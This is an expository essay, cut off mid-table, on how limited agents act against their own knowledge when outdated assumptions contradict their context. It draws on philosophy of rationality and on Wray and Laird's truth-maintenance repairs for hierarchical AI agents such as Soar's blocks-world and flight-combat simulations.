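# How inconsistent beliefs lead limited agents to irrational action

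## Limited agents, their beliefs, and what makes an action irrational

An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs to achieve goals. People and many animals are agents, and arguably so are some computer programs. A resource-bounded agent has too little time, memory and computing power to draw or check every consequence of its beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, every agent with a body has such limits. A resource-bounded agent works from a few beliefs at a time, so it can act against something it knows. Philosophers, decision theorists and artificial intelligence researchers have asked how this happens and whether "irrational" is the right word for it.

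Suppose a traveller wants to catch the 10.40 to Leeds. She reads on the departures board that it leaves from platform 4, then goes to buy a coffee. While she is paying, an announcer says the train will leave from platform 9. She hears this and could repeat the announcement a minute later if asked, but she does not connect it with her own plans. She picks up her coffee and walks to platform 4.

A belief is anything she takes to be true, whether or not she is thinking about it. She has believed for years that Leeds is in Yorkshire, though she has no need to think about it this morning. An assertion is something she currently holds as true in working memory, the small store of information she uses for whatever she is doing. "Platform 4" is an assertion she holds as she walks, and it was correct when she made it but is now out of date. Her goal is to be on the train. Finding the platform is a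 subtask, and its context is the wider set of assertions, goals and observations within which she carries it out, including the announcement.

A set of assertions is consistent if they can all be true together. The traveller's beliefs are inconsistent. She believes that her train leaves from platform 4, that the 10.40 to Leeds leaves from platform 9, that her train is the 10.40 to Leeds, and that a train leaves from only one platform. Any three of these beliefs are consistent, so she can notice the inconsistency only when she considers all four together.

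### Why no agent can check everything it believes

A truth table is a mechanical test for consistency. It lists every way a set of statements could be true or false, one per row, and the set is consistent if at least one row makes all the statements true. Notes from the University of Miami recommend running this check on a set of axioms before drawing conclusions from it. In a simplified version of the station case, let p stand for "my train leaves from platform 4" and q for "the announcer has moved my train to platform 9". The traveller believes p, q, and "if q then not p".

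| p | q | if q then not p | Are all three beliefs true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | no, q is false |
| false | true | true | no, p is false |
| false | false | true | no, p and q are both false |

No row of the truth table makes all the beliefs true, so the beliefs are inconsistent. Checking the table takes a few seconds with two propositions. But each further proposition splits every row in two, so a table for n independent propositions has 2ⁿ rows.

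In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) calculated how quickly truth tables become too large to check. He imagined an ideal computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, which comes to about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second. In 20 billion years (about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds), longer than the universe has existed on present estimates, it would check about 1.8 × 10⁴¹ rows. A table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would have checked just over half of it. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more propositions in the same time.

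An adult has far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak also roughly estimated that an adult mind holds about 2.3 million items, counting vocabulary, general knowledge, goals and memories of particular episodes. People can disagree about where one belief stops and the next begins, but that wouldn't bring the total anywhere near 138.

An agent that compared its beliefs only two at a time could miss an inconsistency. The traveller's four beliefs are inconsistent together, but checking them in pairs, or even in threes, would find nothing wrong. Checking pairs is much less work than checking the whole set with a truth table. A set of 140 beliefs has only 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could check in a month, but its truth table has about 1.4 × 10⁴² rows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article mistakenly presents this larger figure as the number of pairs.

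Cherniak's figures are for one slow method. A program that searches cleverly can skip most of the rows and often check much larger sets than his. Whether any method is fast on every set is an open problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the conjecture that P is smaller than NP as perhaps the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. (P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows moderately with their size; NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly.) If the conjecture is true, as most specialists expect, no method of checking consistency is fast in all cases. A stronger limit has been proved for beliefs that involve "every" and "some". As Cherniak points out, Church's theorem rules out any algorithm, however long it runs, that decides in every case whether a statement follows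 from given premises.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that human short-term memory holds about seven items, give or take two, and Nelson Cowan's later work suggests the limit may be as low as four. The traveller needs to keep four statements in mind to see her mistake, while also paying for a coffee. The comparison is loose, since people can group several facts into a single "chunk", and many travellers do notice platform changes. Rehearsing some information can also apparently make related information harder to remember. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reports an experiment in which Macrae and MacLeod (1999) gave people 20 facts about a fictional island and had half the participants practise ten of the facts. Those who practised remembered their ten better, but remembered the other ten worse than people who had practised nothing.

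### Acting against one's own knowledge

The traveller could not have checked everything she believes, but it still seems fair to complain that she walked to platform 4. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, put this kind of complaint in everyday terms in *The Knowledge Level* (1982): "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?"

Newell proposed a way to describe intelligent systems, human or artificial, by what they know and what they want, leaving out how they store or compute anything. At this "knowledge level", a single law, which he called the principle of rationality, governs behaviour: an agent that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals selects that action.

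The principle does not require an agent to choose the best action. If two actions both lead to the goal, the agent selects both as candidates, and the principle gives no reason to prefer the cheaper or quicker one unless the agent also has the goal of saving money or time. Newell added a rule that an agent with two goals favours actions that serve both, but he insisted that no set of such rules will settle every choice. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and must signal to her lover which to open. She wants him alive, but she does not want to lose him. Her knowledge and goals, however fully one describes them, do not determine her choice, so she does not breach the principle whichever door she picks.

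The traveller has no such excuse. She has one relevant goal, walking to platform 9 would achieve it, and her beliefs already include everything she needs to work this out. Newell meant his principle as a law for predicting behaviour, but it can also serve as a standard: an action is irrational when it conflicts with the agent's own knowledge and goals. This depends only on what the agent believes and wants, so it doesn't matter whether Leeds is worth the fare.

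This use of "irrational" is closer to the economist's than to the logician's. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Jon Doyle (1992) separates a logical sense of the word, which people use to judge thoughts, from an economic sense, which they use to judge choices. Someone who asserts a statement and its opposite is irrational in the logical sense, while someone who keeps buying lottery tickets to get rich is irrational in the economic sense. Doyle notes that buying them for fun may be perfectly rational. The economic theory requires a full ranking of the alternatives, and usually probabilities as well. Newell's principle requires only knowledge and goals, which are enough to show that the traveller acts irrationally.

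Doyle also points out that the theory of rational choice does not require anyone to calculate. A person who copies a better-informed companion without thinking can choose rationally, so long as the choice is in fact the one to prefer. Likewise, the traveller would not have been irrational if she had followed the crowd to platform 9 without thinking. Whether she is irrational depends on what she does, given what she knows, so going to platform 4 would have been irrational however long she had thought about it.

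For a resource-bounded agent, "knowledge" in this standard has to mean what the agent already holds, plus what it could infer from this in a few steps with the means it has at the time. Newell's definition is much broader. His agent's body of knowledge has no size limit, and an agent that knows certain logical formulas knows everything that anyone could infer from them. Under that definition, almost everyone would count as irrational. A chess player who knows the rules would "know" the winning line in every position that has one, and would act irrationally each time she missed it.

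How few is a matter of degree, but a rough test is whether the agent would work out the answer if she asked herself the question. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, observes that people often say "If I'd only asked myself whether q was true", and go on to say that they could then have worked it out and acted on it. If someone asks the traveller which platform her train leaves from, there's a good chance that she will realise her mistake and turn round, even though the question gave her no new fact about trains. But if someone asks the chess player whether she has a winning move in a hard position, she will still be looking for one hours later.

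In *Irrationality* (2025), Sullivan-Bissett considers a person who believes p and believes that if p then q, but does not infer q. She counts the lapse as more severe if the person is actively aware of both premises at the time. Cherniak makes the same distinction with a trumpet player who believes that the landlord gets angry when he plays, and believes that he is playing. If he is thinking of both and still cannot see that the landlord will be angry, that is a serious failure of reasoning, but if he has never put them together, the lapse is an ordinary one. The traveller's lapse is also ordinary, because she was thinking of the platform number but did not connect it with the announcement she had in memory.

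### Four cases that look similar

People also call other things irrational, and some of them are easy to mistake for the traveller's lapse.

In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a woman who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. They use the term "structural rationality" to mean that a person's attitudes fit together. Hers don't, and anyone can tell this without knowing anything about her cooking or her evidence. But she may never face a choice that depends on these beliefs, in which case her attitudes are incoherent and none of her actions is irrational.

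An agent can also act irrationally when his beliefs are consistent. Cherniak describes an agent who believes that if it rains the dam will break, and that it is raining. The agent also believes that he is below the dam and would drown if it broke, and he does not want to die. He never concludes that the dam will break, so he does not flee. His beliefs are consistent, but staying put conflicts with what he knows and wants. Inconsistent beliefs are therefore only one cause of irrational action, though an important one. The traveller would have been far more likely to think about the announcement if she had not already had an answer in her outdated belief about platform 4.

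The second case is one of Sullivan-Bissett's. Katie believes that her wife is faithful, despite strong evidence of an affair. Suppose she books a holiday for their anniversary. The booking is sensible given what she believes and wants. If she is at fault, it is for how she has handled the evidence, and any fault in the booking comes from that. The traveller also had evidence, the announcement at the station, but she differs from Katie because she accepted it. When asked about the platform, she corrects herself, whereas Katie, when asked whether her wife is faithful, says yes. A traveller who heard the announcement and decided on flimsy grounds that the announcer had muddled two trains would be like Katie. If Katie half knows the truth and is hiding it from herself, it becomes hard to say which of the two cases fits her better.

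An action can turn out badly through bad luck without being irrational. In an example from John Broome, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella, and she has no way of knowing it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that philosophers have used this example to argue that the salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet Lois cannot be irrational for ignoring a reason she is unaware of. Similarly, a traveller who was out of earshot of the announcement walks to the same platform as our traveller and misses the same train, but she has done nothing irrational. Nor does good luck make an irrational action rational. If the railway switches the 10.40 back to platform 4 at the last minute, our traveller catches it, but her walk was still at odds with what she knew when she set out.

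Weakness of will, or akrasia, is the hardest case to separate from the irrationality that comes from limited resources. Sullivan-Bissett's example is Fred, who leaves his umbrella at home against his better judgement. He knows that it is likely to rain and that turning up wet could cost him a business deal. His action conflicts with his own knowledge and goals, so the definition as it stands applies to him. But Fred sees the conflict as he closes the door, while the traveller does not see hers until it is too late. With a better memory, or a moment to run through what she had heard, she would have gone to platform 9. Neither would help Fred, who has already reached the right conclusion and is ignoring it. An agent with unlimited memory and computing power could still be weak-willed like Fred, but it could never be in the traveller's position. Irrationality that comes from limited resources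 therefore has one further condition, that the agent does not notice the conflict as it acts.

### Whether an agent can know what it does not use

All of this assumes that the traveller does know about platform 9. There is a respectable argument that she does not.

Beliefs are not visible, which raises the question of how anyone finds out what another agent believes. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in a passage Cherniak quotes, held that an observer can make sense of someone as having beliefs only by finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in their thought and behaviour. Daniel Dennett turned a similar idea into a procedure, the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purposes, and then what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further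 those wants. Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern it only through this strategy, and that the success of the prediction proves the belief is there.

The same reasoning applies to the woman at the station, who wants the 10.40 to Leeds and walks to platform 4. A rational agent with that goal would do so only if she believed that the train left from there, so that is what the woman believes, and she evidently didn't take in the announcement. On this account she is simply mistaken, as Lois is about the fish. Whenever an agent seems to act against a piece of knowledge, the action is evidence that the agent lacked the knowledge. Newell's definition invites the same inference, because for him knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. If that is right, irrational action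 in the traveller's sense does not exist, and the cases that look like it are cases of ignorance.

Newell called the knowledge level an approximation, and said that whole ranges of behaviour may make sense only at the level below, where one looks at how the agent stores and processes symbols. The walk to platform 4 is a good candidate, since we would naturally explain it by what was and wasn't in her working memory. Newell's caveat acknowledges that the method of ascription fails in some cases, but doesn't provide an alternative.

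In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Mark Jago accepts most of Dennett's outlook but argues that Dennett's procedure of treating agents as perfect reasoners gets limited agents wrong. For example, a student sitting a first-year logic exam believes that she should answer the questions and that she should give the answers she thinks are true. An observer who treats her as a perfect reasoner will predict close to full marks, since the right answers follow by logic alone, but few students get full marks. By the same reasoning, a mathematics student who knows the axioms of a theory would already believe all its theorems, and no mathematical discovery could surprise her. Jago concludes that an observer should not ascribe to agents any belief that they could not assent to, given their cognitive limits.

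Dennett recognised that nobody is perfectly rational, and he advised starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as circumstances require. Jago asks how far to revise and by what rule, and he considers two answers. The first comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who measured logical competence by how deeply a person can nest "every" and "some" and still follow the sentence. On this measure, the agent still believes every truth of propositional logic, which lacks those words, however complex that truth is. The measure also gives her the same level of competence for everything, although a mathematician may prove a hard theorem in her own field and then get stuck on an easier corollary. The second answer is to rank beliefs by the number of steps that separate them from the agent's evidence, and remove the most remote ones first. This also fails to capture uneven competence, because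 people follow some lines of thought much further than others.

Experiments provide evidence of this unevenness. In the Wason selection task, people see four two-sided cards and a rule of the form "if a then b", and must say which cards they need to turn over to check whether the rule is true. Sullivan-Bissett reports that more than 90 per cent get it wrong. When Richard Griggs and James Cox gave college students a version in which the rule was about the legal drinking age, 75 per cent got it right. Both versions require the same logic, so a single setting for how rational a person is will not predict both results.

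In Jago's alternative, an observer starts with what the agent says or shows by its actions that it accepts, and adds the everyday truths that its senses have given it directly. These are the agent's minimal beliefs, and it has not had to infer any of them. The observer then adds conclusions one inference at a time, up to a limited number of steps. To explain why someone took an umbrella, she needs the fact that the person saw black clouds, their beliefs that black clouds tend to bring rain and that umbrellas keep people dry, and their wish to stay dry. She does not have to suppose that the person believes every truth of logic.

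Jago models this as a tree whose root is B₀, the set of the agent's minimal beliefs. Each step down the tree adds one new conclusion that the agent's rules of inference allow. An agent that reasons to depth δ (delta) believes whatever it can have reached after δ steps along some branch. In the notation of modal logic, where ◇ means "after some possible next step", an agent believes φ exactly when φ with δ diamonds in front of it holds at the root. Everything that follows from B₀ lies at the far end of the deductive branches, and Jago calls these consequences the agent's commitments. An agent need not believe its commitments but is answerable for them, in that someone who points one out can expect the agent either to accept it or to give up something else. To deal with the unevenness, Jago leaves out off-topic branches.

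On this account, the traveller's minimal beliefs include the note about platform 4, the fact that hers is the 10.40, and the announcement, since she can repeat it and does not dispute it. One inference from these beliefs gives "my train leaves from platform 9". A second, which uses the fact that trains leave from only one platform, gives "my train does not leave from platform 4". At depth zero she believes neither conclusion, which explains her walk. She is nonetheless committed to both by beliefs that the observer ascribed to her on grounds other than her walk. The defender of Dennett is therefore partly right, since there is a good sense in which she does not believe that her train leaves from platform 9. It does not follow that she is merely ignorant, as Lois is. Lois could not discover the salmonella by reasoning from what she believes, however long she tried, whereas the traveller could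 work out her platform in one inference.

Jago lets the observer choose δ to explain the behaviour in question. This is a weakness, because an observer who chooses δ afresh for every action can set it to zero whenever something goes wrong, and then no action counts as irrational. The observer can avoid this by basing δ on what else the agent does in similar situations. If the traveller changes trains every week and usually copes with a change of platform, then she can take that one step, and this morning she did not take it. With a computer program, the observer may not have to guess, since, as Jago says, the observer can use the rules of inference that the program actually runs on. Jago compares the remaining borderline cases to the shades between red and orange, where any sharp line is artificial but the two ends are plainly different colours.

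His argument also doesn't refute Davidson's more modest claim, which concerned a large degree of rationality, not necessarily perfection. If an agent's actions never fitted the beliefs that observers ascribed to it, they would have no reason to keep ascribing them. Cherniak accepts this, and holds that having beliefs takes some rationality but far less than the ideal. An irrational action can therefore only be an exception for an agent that mostly acts on what it knows. The traveller found the right station, read the board correctly and paid for her coffee with the right coins. If she had not managed things like that, nobody would have grounds for saying that she knew about platform 9.

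## How a local assumption comes to contradict its context

Acting on an assumption one does not believe is often sensible. When the traveller planned her trip to the station earlier that morning, she believed the taxi would take about 25 minutes. She allowed 40, because missing the train would be much worse than waiting an extra 15 minutes at the station, and left home at 9.55 to catch the 10.40. At 10.10 her neighbour rang to ask whether he could still catch the same train. She told him to get in a taxi at once, since 25 minutes would probably be enough.

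The traveller did what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls accepting a proposition in a context. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that attitudes other than belief also guide action. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is also relevant. The traveller had good reason to accept the 40-minute figure when planning her own journey. If she had used it for her neighbour, he would have stayed at home and missed a train he could probably have caught.

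Bratman adds that what someone accepts can leave out some of her beliefs and include things she does not believe. He also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. The traveller did more than suppose, for the sake of argument, that the drive takes 40 minutes, because she acted on it by getting into a taxi, and she was not pretending for anyone's benefit.

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen similarly distinguishes belief, which is involuntary, from acceptance, which is a policy one adopts. He asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who has read about the defendant's past in a newspaper may be unable to stop believing that he is guilty. She can still decide to start from the premise that he is innocent and let only the evidence in court change that premise.

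None of this is irrational in the way that walking to platform 4 is, since that action conflicts with the agent's own knowledge and goals. The traveller knows that traffic varies and she wants to catch her train, so leaving early fits both. Bratman's essay on acceptance, reprinted in *Faces of Intention* (1999), starts from agents with serious resource limitations, who rely on plans made in advance. He requires such plans to be consistent with the agent's beliefs. Her plan meets this requirement, because if the drive does take 25 minutes, she arrives early. The two cases also differ in how she would respond to a question about her belief. If someone asks how long the drive takes, she says 25 minutes and still leaves at 9.55, whereas being asked about her platform would probably make her turn round.

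Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, goes further and argues that people construct, case by case, the beliefs and preferences they use to deliberate. On his account, these are distinct from people's stable background attitudes, and the current goal limits what is relevant. For instance, someone choosing what to wear may sort tomorrow's weather into rain and no rain and ignore temperature. This saves a limited agent much work, and she can return to the finer distinctions if she needs them.

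Some would deny that the traveller takes something for granted without believing it. Muñoz (2017) describes a familiar, though disputed, requirement that one must believe a proposition to take it for granted in reasoning about what to do. A defender of this requirement could say that the traveller's real premise is that the drive might take 40 minutes, which she does believe. That description is fair, and a defender could probably find one for the juror too. Either way, the traveller has adopted a premise to suit a particular situation, and the situation can change. If she hears at 9.50 that roadworks have added half an hour to the drive, 40 minutes is no longer a cautious estimate. If she leaves at 9.55 anyway, she makes the same kind of mistake she later makes at the station.

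### How a program keeps track of its reasons

Designers of reasoning programs had to deal with outdated premises early on. According to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a separate module that maintained the beliefs of a problem-solving program. He called it a truth maintenance system. Doyle (1983) later used the name "reason maintenance system", which he thought less deceptive. The later name is more accurate, since the module keeps track of the program's reasons and cannot independently find out what is true.

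*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes two kinds of assertion in a program with such a system. An entailment comes with a justification, which is a record of the reasons for it, and the system withdraws the entailment when those reasons no longer hold. An assumption is something the program has decided to treat as true. It needs no justification and stays until something removes it. Programs often treat sensor readings as assumptions. If the traveller's mind worked like this, her memory might contain the following after she had read the departures board.

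| | Assertion | Kind | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | The 10.40 leaves from platform 4 | assumption, read from the board | none needed |
| b | My train is the 10.40 | assumption | none needed |
| c | Platform 4 is across the footbridge | assumption | none needed |
| d | My train leaves from platform 4 | entailment | a and b |
| e | I need to cross the footbridge | entailment | c and d |

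If she drops (a), the system withdraws (d), because (a) was one of the reasons for it, and then (e), which depended on (d). Nobody has to write a special rule to stop her heading for the footbridge when the platform changes.

But the system will not drop (a) by itself. The announcement gives her a new assumption, that the 10.40 leaves from platform 9, which can remain in memory alongside (a), while all the recorded reasons for (d) and (e) stay in place. To get rid of (a), she needs further knowledge, such as a rule that a later announcement overrides the board. Wray and Laird conclude that keeping such a program consistent largely means managing its assumptions, and that whoever supplies its knowledge has to do this.

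### Why an agent needs assumptions that persist

An agent could avoid such contradictions by making no assumptions and holding only beliefs that follow from its current sensor readings. Theo, an architecture from the early 1990s, worked this way. Wray and Laird report that, as a result, it could not generally remember what it had sensed before.

The traveller would have the same trouble when she turned away from the board, because any entailment that depended on seeing the platform number would disappear. To remember the number, she needs an assertion that remains after she can no longer see it.

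Counting also requires persistence. Suppose an agent has counted two aircraft and then sees another, so it replaces "the count is 2" with "the count is 3". If the new count were an entailment, the old count would be one of its recorded reasons. Since the agent has deleted the old count, the system would immediately withdraw the new one. Logicians call this kind of step nonmonotonic, meaning that new information removes an earlier conclusion as well as adding a new one.

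Agents also have to reason about things they have not established. An aircraft's altitude and speed might suggest that it is on a reconnaissance flight, and an agent may want to work out what follows if it is. To do that, the agent must temporarily assume the guess is true without proof.

### Subtasks with memories of their own

The problem is harder to manage in an agent that divides its work into subtasks. Many artificial agents do this, including those built on Soar, a general-purpose architecture that Laird developed with Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. A high-level task such as "fly to Miami" breaks down into smaller ones, and eventually into something like "turn to heading 135". A designer can write the turning subtask once, without considering the larger task, and reuse it in many missions.

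In the agents Wray and Laird describe, each subtask also has its own memory, which the agent creates when the subtask starts and deletes when it ends. If a subtask starts another subtask, the agent adds the new subtask's memory below the first, forming a stack. The higher memories are the context for the lower ones.

The context can change at almost any moment while a subtask is running. The truth maintenance system can trace the reasons for entailments lower in the stack up to the context and withdraw any that have lost their support. According to the Soar manual, the conclusions of Soar's ordinary inference rules do not persist. An assumption in the subtask may have depended on the context just as much when the agent made it, but it persists, so it can stay in force after the part of the context that led to it has gone.

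A designer can write rules to catch these cases, but for each assumption the rules have to cover every change at any higher level that should cancel it. Wray and Laird found this work tedious, costly and often incomplete. One of their examples is a flight-combat program with more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten deep. Rules that reach across levels also defeat much of the purpose of having subtasks, because whoever writes the turning subtask has to think about Miami too.

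### The space that was no longer empty

The simpler of Wray and Laird's two examples comes from the blocks world, a toy domain that artificial intelligence researchers have used for decades. An agent controls a gripper above a table and has to build a tower from three numbered blocks, with block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. In their version, the Dynamic Blocks World, things can change while the agent is working.

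Block 3 has to go at the bottom, and block 2 is in the way. The agent picks up block 2 and starts a subtask to put it down in a free space on the table. It may not be able to observe directly that a space is free, so it infers this from several other facts and stores the result, "empty", as an assumption in the subtask's memory.

Block 3 then suddenly appears in that space, underneath block 2. The context has changed, and the space is no longer a good place to put a block on the table. But the subtask's memory still contains "empty", so the agent tries to put block 2 where block 3 already is, even though it knows that a block should not go into an occupied space. The change has also given the agent a chance to continue the tower, because block 2 belongs on top of block 3.

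The situation in this example arose in an experimental system. Wray and Laird deliberately put an existing blocks agent in it, and the agent failed. Its designer had assumed that blocks stay where they are, so the agent lacked the knowledge to recognise one that moved.

One objection to that explanation is that the agent may simply have lacked the relevant knowledge, like Lois with her contaminated fish. Wray and Laird report that another agent, with the same knowledge but a different way of managing its memory, successfully put block 2 on block 3. If so, the agent that failed already knew enough to succeed. But the comparison is not entirely clean, because they added 16 rules when they converted the blocks agent to the new kind of memory. It now had to choose subtasks while already holding a block, as it was in this test. Their original description of the example is a safer guide. If the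 context contains the new position of block 3, and the agent knows not to use occupied spaces, it needs only one short inference to see its mistake.

### The count that was out of date

The other example, a program called TacAir-Soar, involves more serious decisions. Its agents fly military aircraft in a real-time combat simulation. Each agent perceives only what a real pilot would learn from sight and instruments, and it cannot predict with certainty what other agents will do.

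Two of these agents are on patrol, one leading and the other flying as its wing. Enemy aircraft enter the area, and the leader decides to intercept them. If its orders forbid deadly force, it tries to scare the enemy away, however many aircraft there are. If they allow it, the leader attacks offensively when the friendly aircraft equal or outnumber the enemy, and defensively when they are outnumbered.

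If deadly force is allowed, the leader starts a subtask to count the aircraft. It has to work out which side each one is on, remember which ones it has already considered, and leave out any that are not combatants. This process is too complicated for the count to be an entailment, so the leader stores the count as an assumption. If it finds three enemy aircraft and two friendly ones, it chooses a defensive attack and breaks that down into further subtasks.

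Then one enemy aircraft flees. The sides are now equal, and by the leader's own rules it should switch to an offensive attack. But the stored count is still three against two, so the leader continues to defend. A standard truth maintenance system does not help, because it withdraws only entailments, and the stored count is an assumption. Other agents may suffer too, since Wray and Laird point out that friendly agents in the same fight may expect the leader to be attacking and act accordingly. If the wing has seen the enemy flee and counted correctly, it could go forward alone.

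The leader and the blocks agent both fail to respond to a change. In *Ensuring Reasoning Consistency in Hierarchical Architectures*, Wray and Laird (1998) had also described agents that respond too soon, acting or drawing a conclusion in a subtask before they have finished working out the higher levels. A leader would do this if it chose its tactic after identifying only two of the three enemy aircraft. Its assumption would conflict with the context as soon as the context was complete, even though the aircraft themselves had not changed.

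### When an outdated assumption leads to irrational action

In both main examples, the agent reaches an irrational action by the same route:

1. The agent made an assumption that depended on something in its context.
2. That part of the context changed.
3. Nothing withdrew the assumption.
4. The agent's next action uses the assumption.

The traveller's walk also fits these steps. Her assumption comes from the departures board, and the announcement is the change. An agent can go wrong in this way only if all four steps occur, but they do not guarantee an irrational action. The table shows how the aircraft example could continue after the leader counts three enemy aircraft against two friendly ones and chooses to defend.

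| What happens next | Is it irrational to keep defending? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One enemy aircraft flees and the leader's radar shows it | yes | By its own rules the leader should now attack |
| A civilian airliner leaves the area | no | The count never depended on the airliner |
| One enemy aircraft flees but the leader's sensors miss it | no | The leader's context has not changed, so it is simply mistaken |
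| One enemy aircraft flees and another arrives, both on radar | no | A new count would also give three |

Either a timely recount or a rule that cancels the count whenever an aircraft leaves would prevent the irrational action in the first row. If new orders forbade deadly force and the leader responded by switching to the scare tactic, the old count could stay in memory without doing harm, because that choice doesn't depend on the number of aircraft.

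In the last row, the context has changed but still supports the assumption. In Wray and Laird's description of the general pattern, an assumption at first depends on A, B and C. The context then changes so that C, D and E would also justify it, and later A disappears. The agent still has good reason to hold the assumption. If a system deleted this useful assumption along with A, the agent would have to work it out again.

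In the last row, the leader's own radar shows the new arrival, and everything the leader knows supports a defensive attack. So it is not merely lucky, as the traveller would be if the railway switched her train back to platform 4. The leader has not repeated the reasoning, but as Doyle observed, a choice can be rational without any calculation.

An assumption can also be wrong without changing what the agent does. If the leader had counted four enemy aircraft and one had fled, its count would be out of date and its assertions inconsistent, but defending would still be rational because three aircraft outnumber two. The same error becomes dangerous only near the point where the rules switch tactics. For this reason, Wray and Laird say only that an unsupported assumption may be inconsistent with its context, and that its effect on behaviour depends on how the agent uses it later.

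*Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (Doyle, 1989) gives a more general reason why inconsistent memories need not lead to bad actions. Doyle treats the entries in an agent's memory as materials from which the agent constructs the beliefs it acts on. When the agent detects an inconsistency among the entries, it can select a consistent subset and reason only from that. The leader could keep both the old count and the new radar report in memory and still choose the right tactic if it based its choice on the report. But it would first have to detect the inconsistency, and nothing in its counting subtask compares the stored number with the radar.

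## Keeping assumptions and context consistent

The leader could have caught its mistake by comparing the stored count with its radar before every move. One number is easy to check, but an agent with hundreds of assertions has no time to compare each one with everything else it knows. Most of the repairs that Wray and Laird consider instead have the program record which facts it used to reach an assumption and withdraw the assumption when one of those facts changes, without checking for contradictions.

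The table compares four repairs. In the last column, n is the number of assertions in a subtask's memory.

| Repair | What the program tracks | What it withdraws | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written consistency rules | The conflicts a designer has thought of | Whatever the rules specify | Designers' time, and failures where a rule is missing |
| Assumption Justification | The facts in the context behind each assumption | Only the assumptions that have lost their support | Up to order n² per subtask |
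| Fixed Hierarchical Justification | The facts that led the agent to start the subtask | The whole subtask | Little computing, but many hand-written rules remain |
| Dynamic Hierarchical Justification | The facts that led the agent to start the subtask, and any that its assumptions have relied on since | The whole subtask | Up to order n per subtask, plus repeated work |

### Tracking assumptions one at a time

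Designers who write consistency rules by hand specify what cannot be true together. The Entropy Reduction Engine, an agent system from the early 1990s, depended on such rules, for example that a robot cannot be in two places at once. Every agent needs some rules of this kind, because two assumptions in the same subtask can contradict each other even if the context has not changed, and none of the automatic repairs prevents that. Wray and Laird wanted to eliminate a different and much longer list of rules, which connect the assumptions in each subtask with every level above it.

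Assumption Justification replaces that list with a record, for each assumption, of the facts in the context that led to it. The system withdraws the assumption when those facts no longer support it. Within the subtask, the assumption still works like any other, so the agent can keep counting or following up a guess.

Compiling the records takes time because, whenever the agent adds an assertion, the system may have to merge the records of every earlier assertion in the subtask. The hundredth assertion can require 99 merges, and a subtask with 100 assertions can require 4,950 in total. For n assertions, the total is at most n(n − 1)/2, so the table lists the work as order n². Doubling the number of assertions roughly quadruples the work in the worst case.

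Replaced assumptions also take up memory. If an agent counts a third aircraft and that aircraft then leaves, the system has to withdraw the new count and restore the old one. It can do this only if it has kept the old count, so it has to keep every assumption the agent replaces. An assumption can also acquire a new set of reasons while the agent is working, and the system has to check these before it withdraws anything.

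Members of the Soar research group at the University of Michigan built Assumption Justification and tried it in Air-Soar, a flight simulation. The new agent took at least twice as long as the original. Some of its subtasks lasted for minutes while the aircraft completed a manoeuvre, and old records kept accumulating. Wray and Laird thought these technical problems might be solvable, but the results were so discouraging that they gave up on the method.

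### One set of reasons for the whole subtask

Keeping one record for the whole subtask takes less computation. This record, the support set, contains facts from the context, and when any of them changes, the system deletes the subtask and everything in its memory. *Maintaining Consistency in Hierarchical Reasoning* (Wray and Laird, 1998) describes this deletion as the key difference from Assumption Justification, which disables only a particular assumption.

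Earlier versions of Soar worked out the support set when a subtask started and never added to it. The Procedural Reasoning System, another agent architecture, also used a fixed set, but a designer had to specify it. A fixed set fails when the agent relies on something that was not a reason for starting the subtask. For example, if the leader starts counting because it has decided to intercept, the support set contains that decision but none of the aircraft it then counts, so an enemy aircraft can flee without changing the set.

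A designer could prevent this by forbidding the subtask to use any fact outside its support set, but would then have to predict every fact the subtask might need. If the set included many facts that rarely mattered, the system would keep deleting the subtask unnecessarily.

Dynamic Hierarchical Justification extends the support set as the agent reasons. Whenever the agent adds an assumption to a subtask, the system goes through the recorded reasons for it:

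1. If a reason is in the context, the system adds it to the support set.
2. If a reason is an entailment in the same subtask, the system traces it back to the context, adds the facts it finds there, and marks the entailment so that it never has to trace it again.
3. If a reason is another assumption in the same subtask, or an entailment it has already traced, the system skips it, because the support set already contains the facts behind it.

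The system traces each assertion at most once, so a subtask with 100 assertions requires at most 100 traces.

Suppose the traveller's mind worked like this at the station. After reading the departures board, she holds six assertions at the top level, which is the context for her subtask of getting to the train:

- A: My train leaves from platform 4.
- B: The train has not left yet.
- C: The lift to the footbridge is working.
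- D: My suitcase is heavy.
- E: My seat is in the front carriage.
- F: It is raining.

She starts the subtask because of A and B, so these are the first members of its support set. She then adds five assertions to the subtask's memory.

| | New assertion | Kind | Recorded reasons | Support set afterwards |
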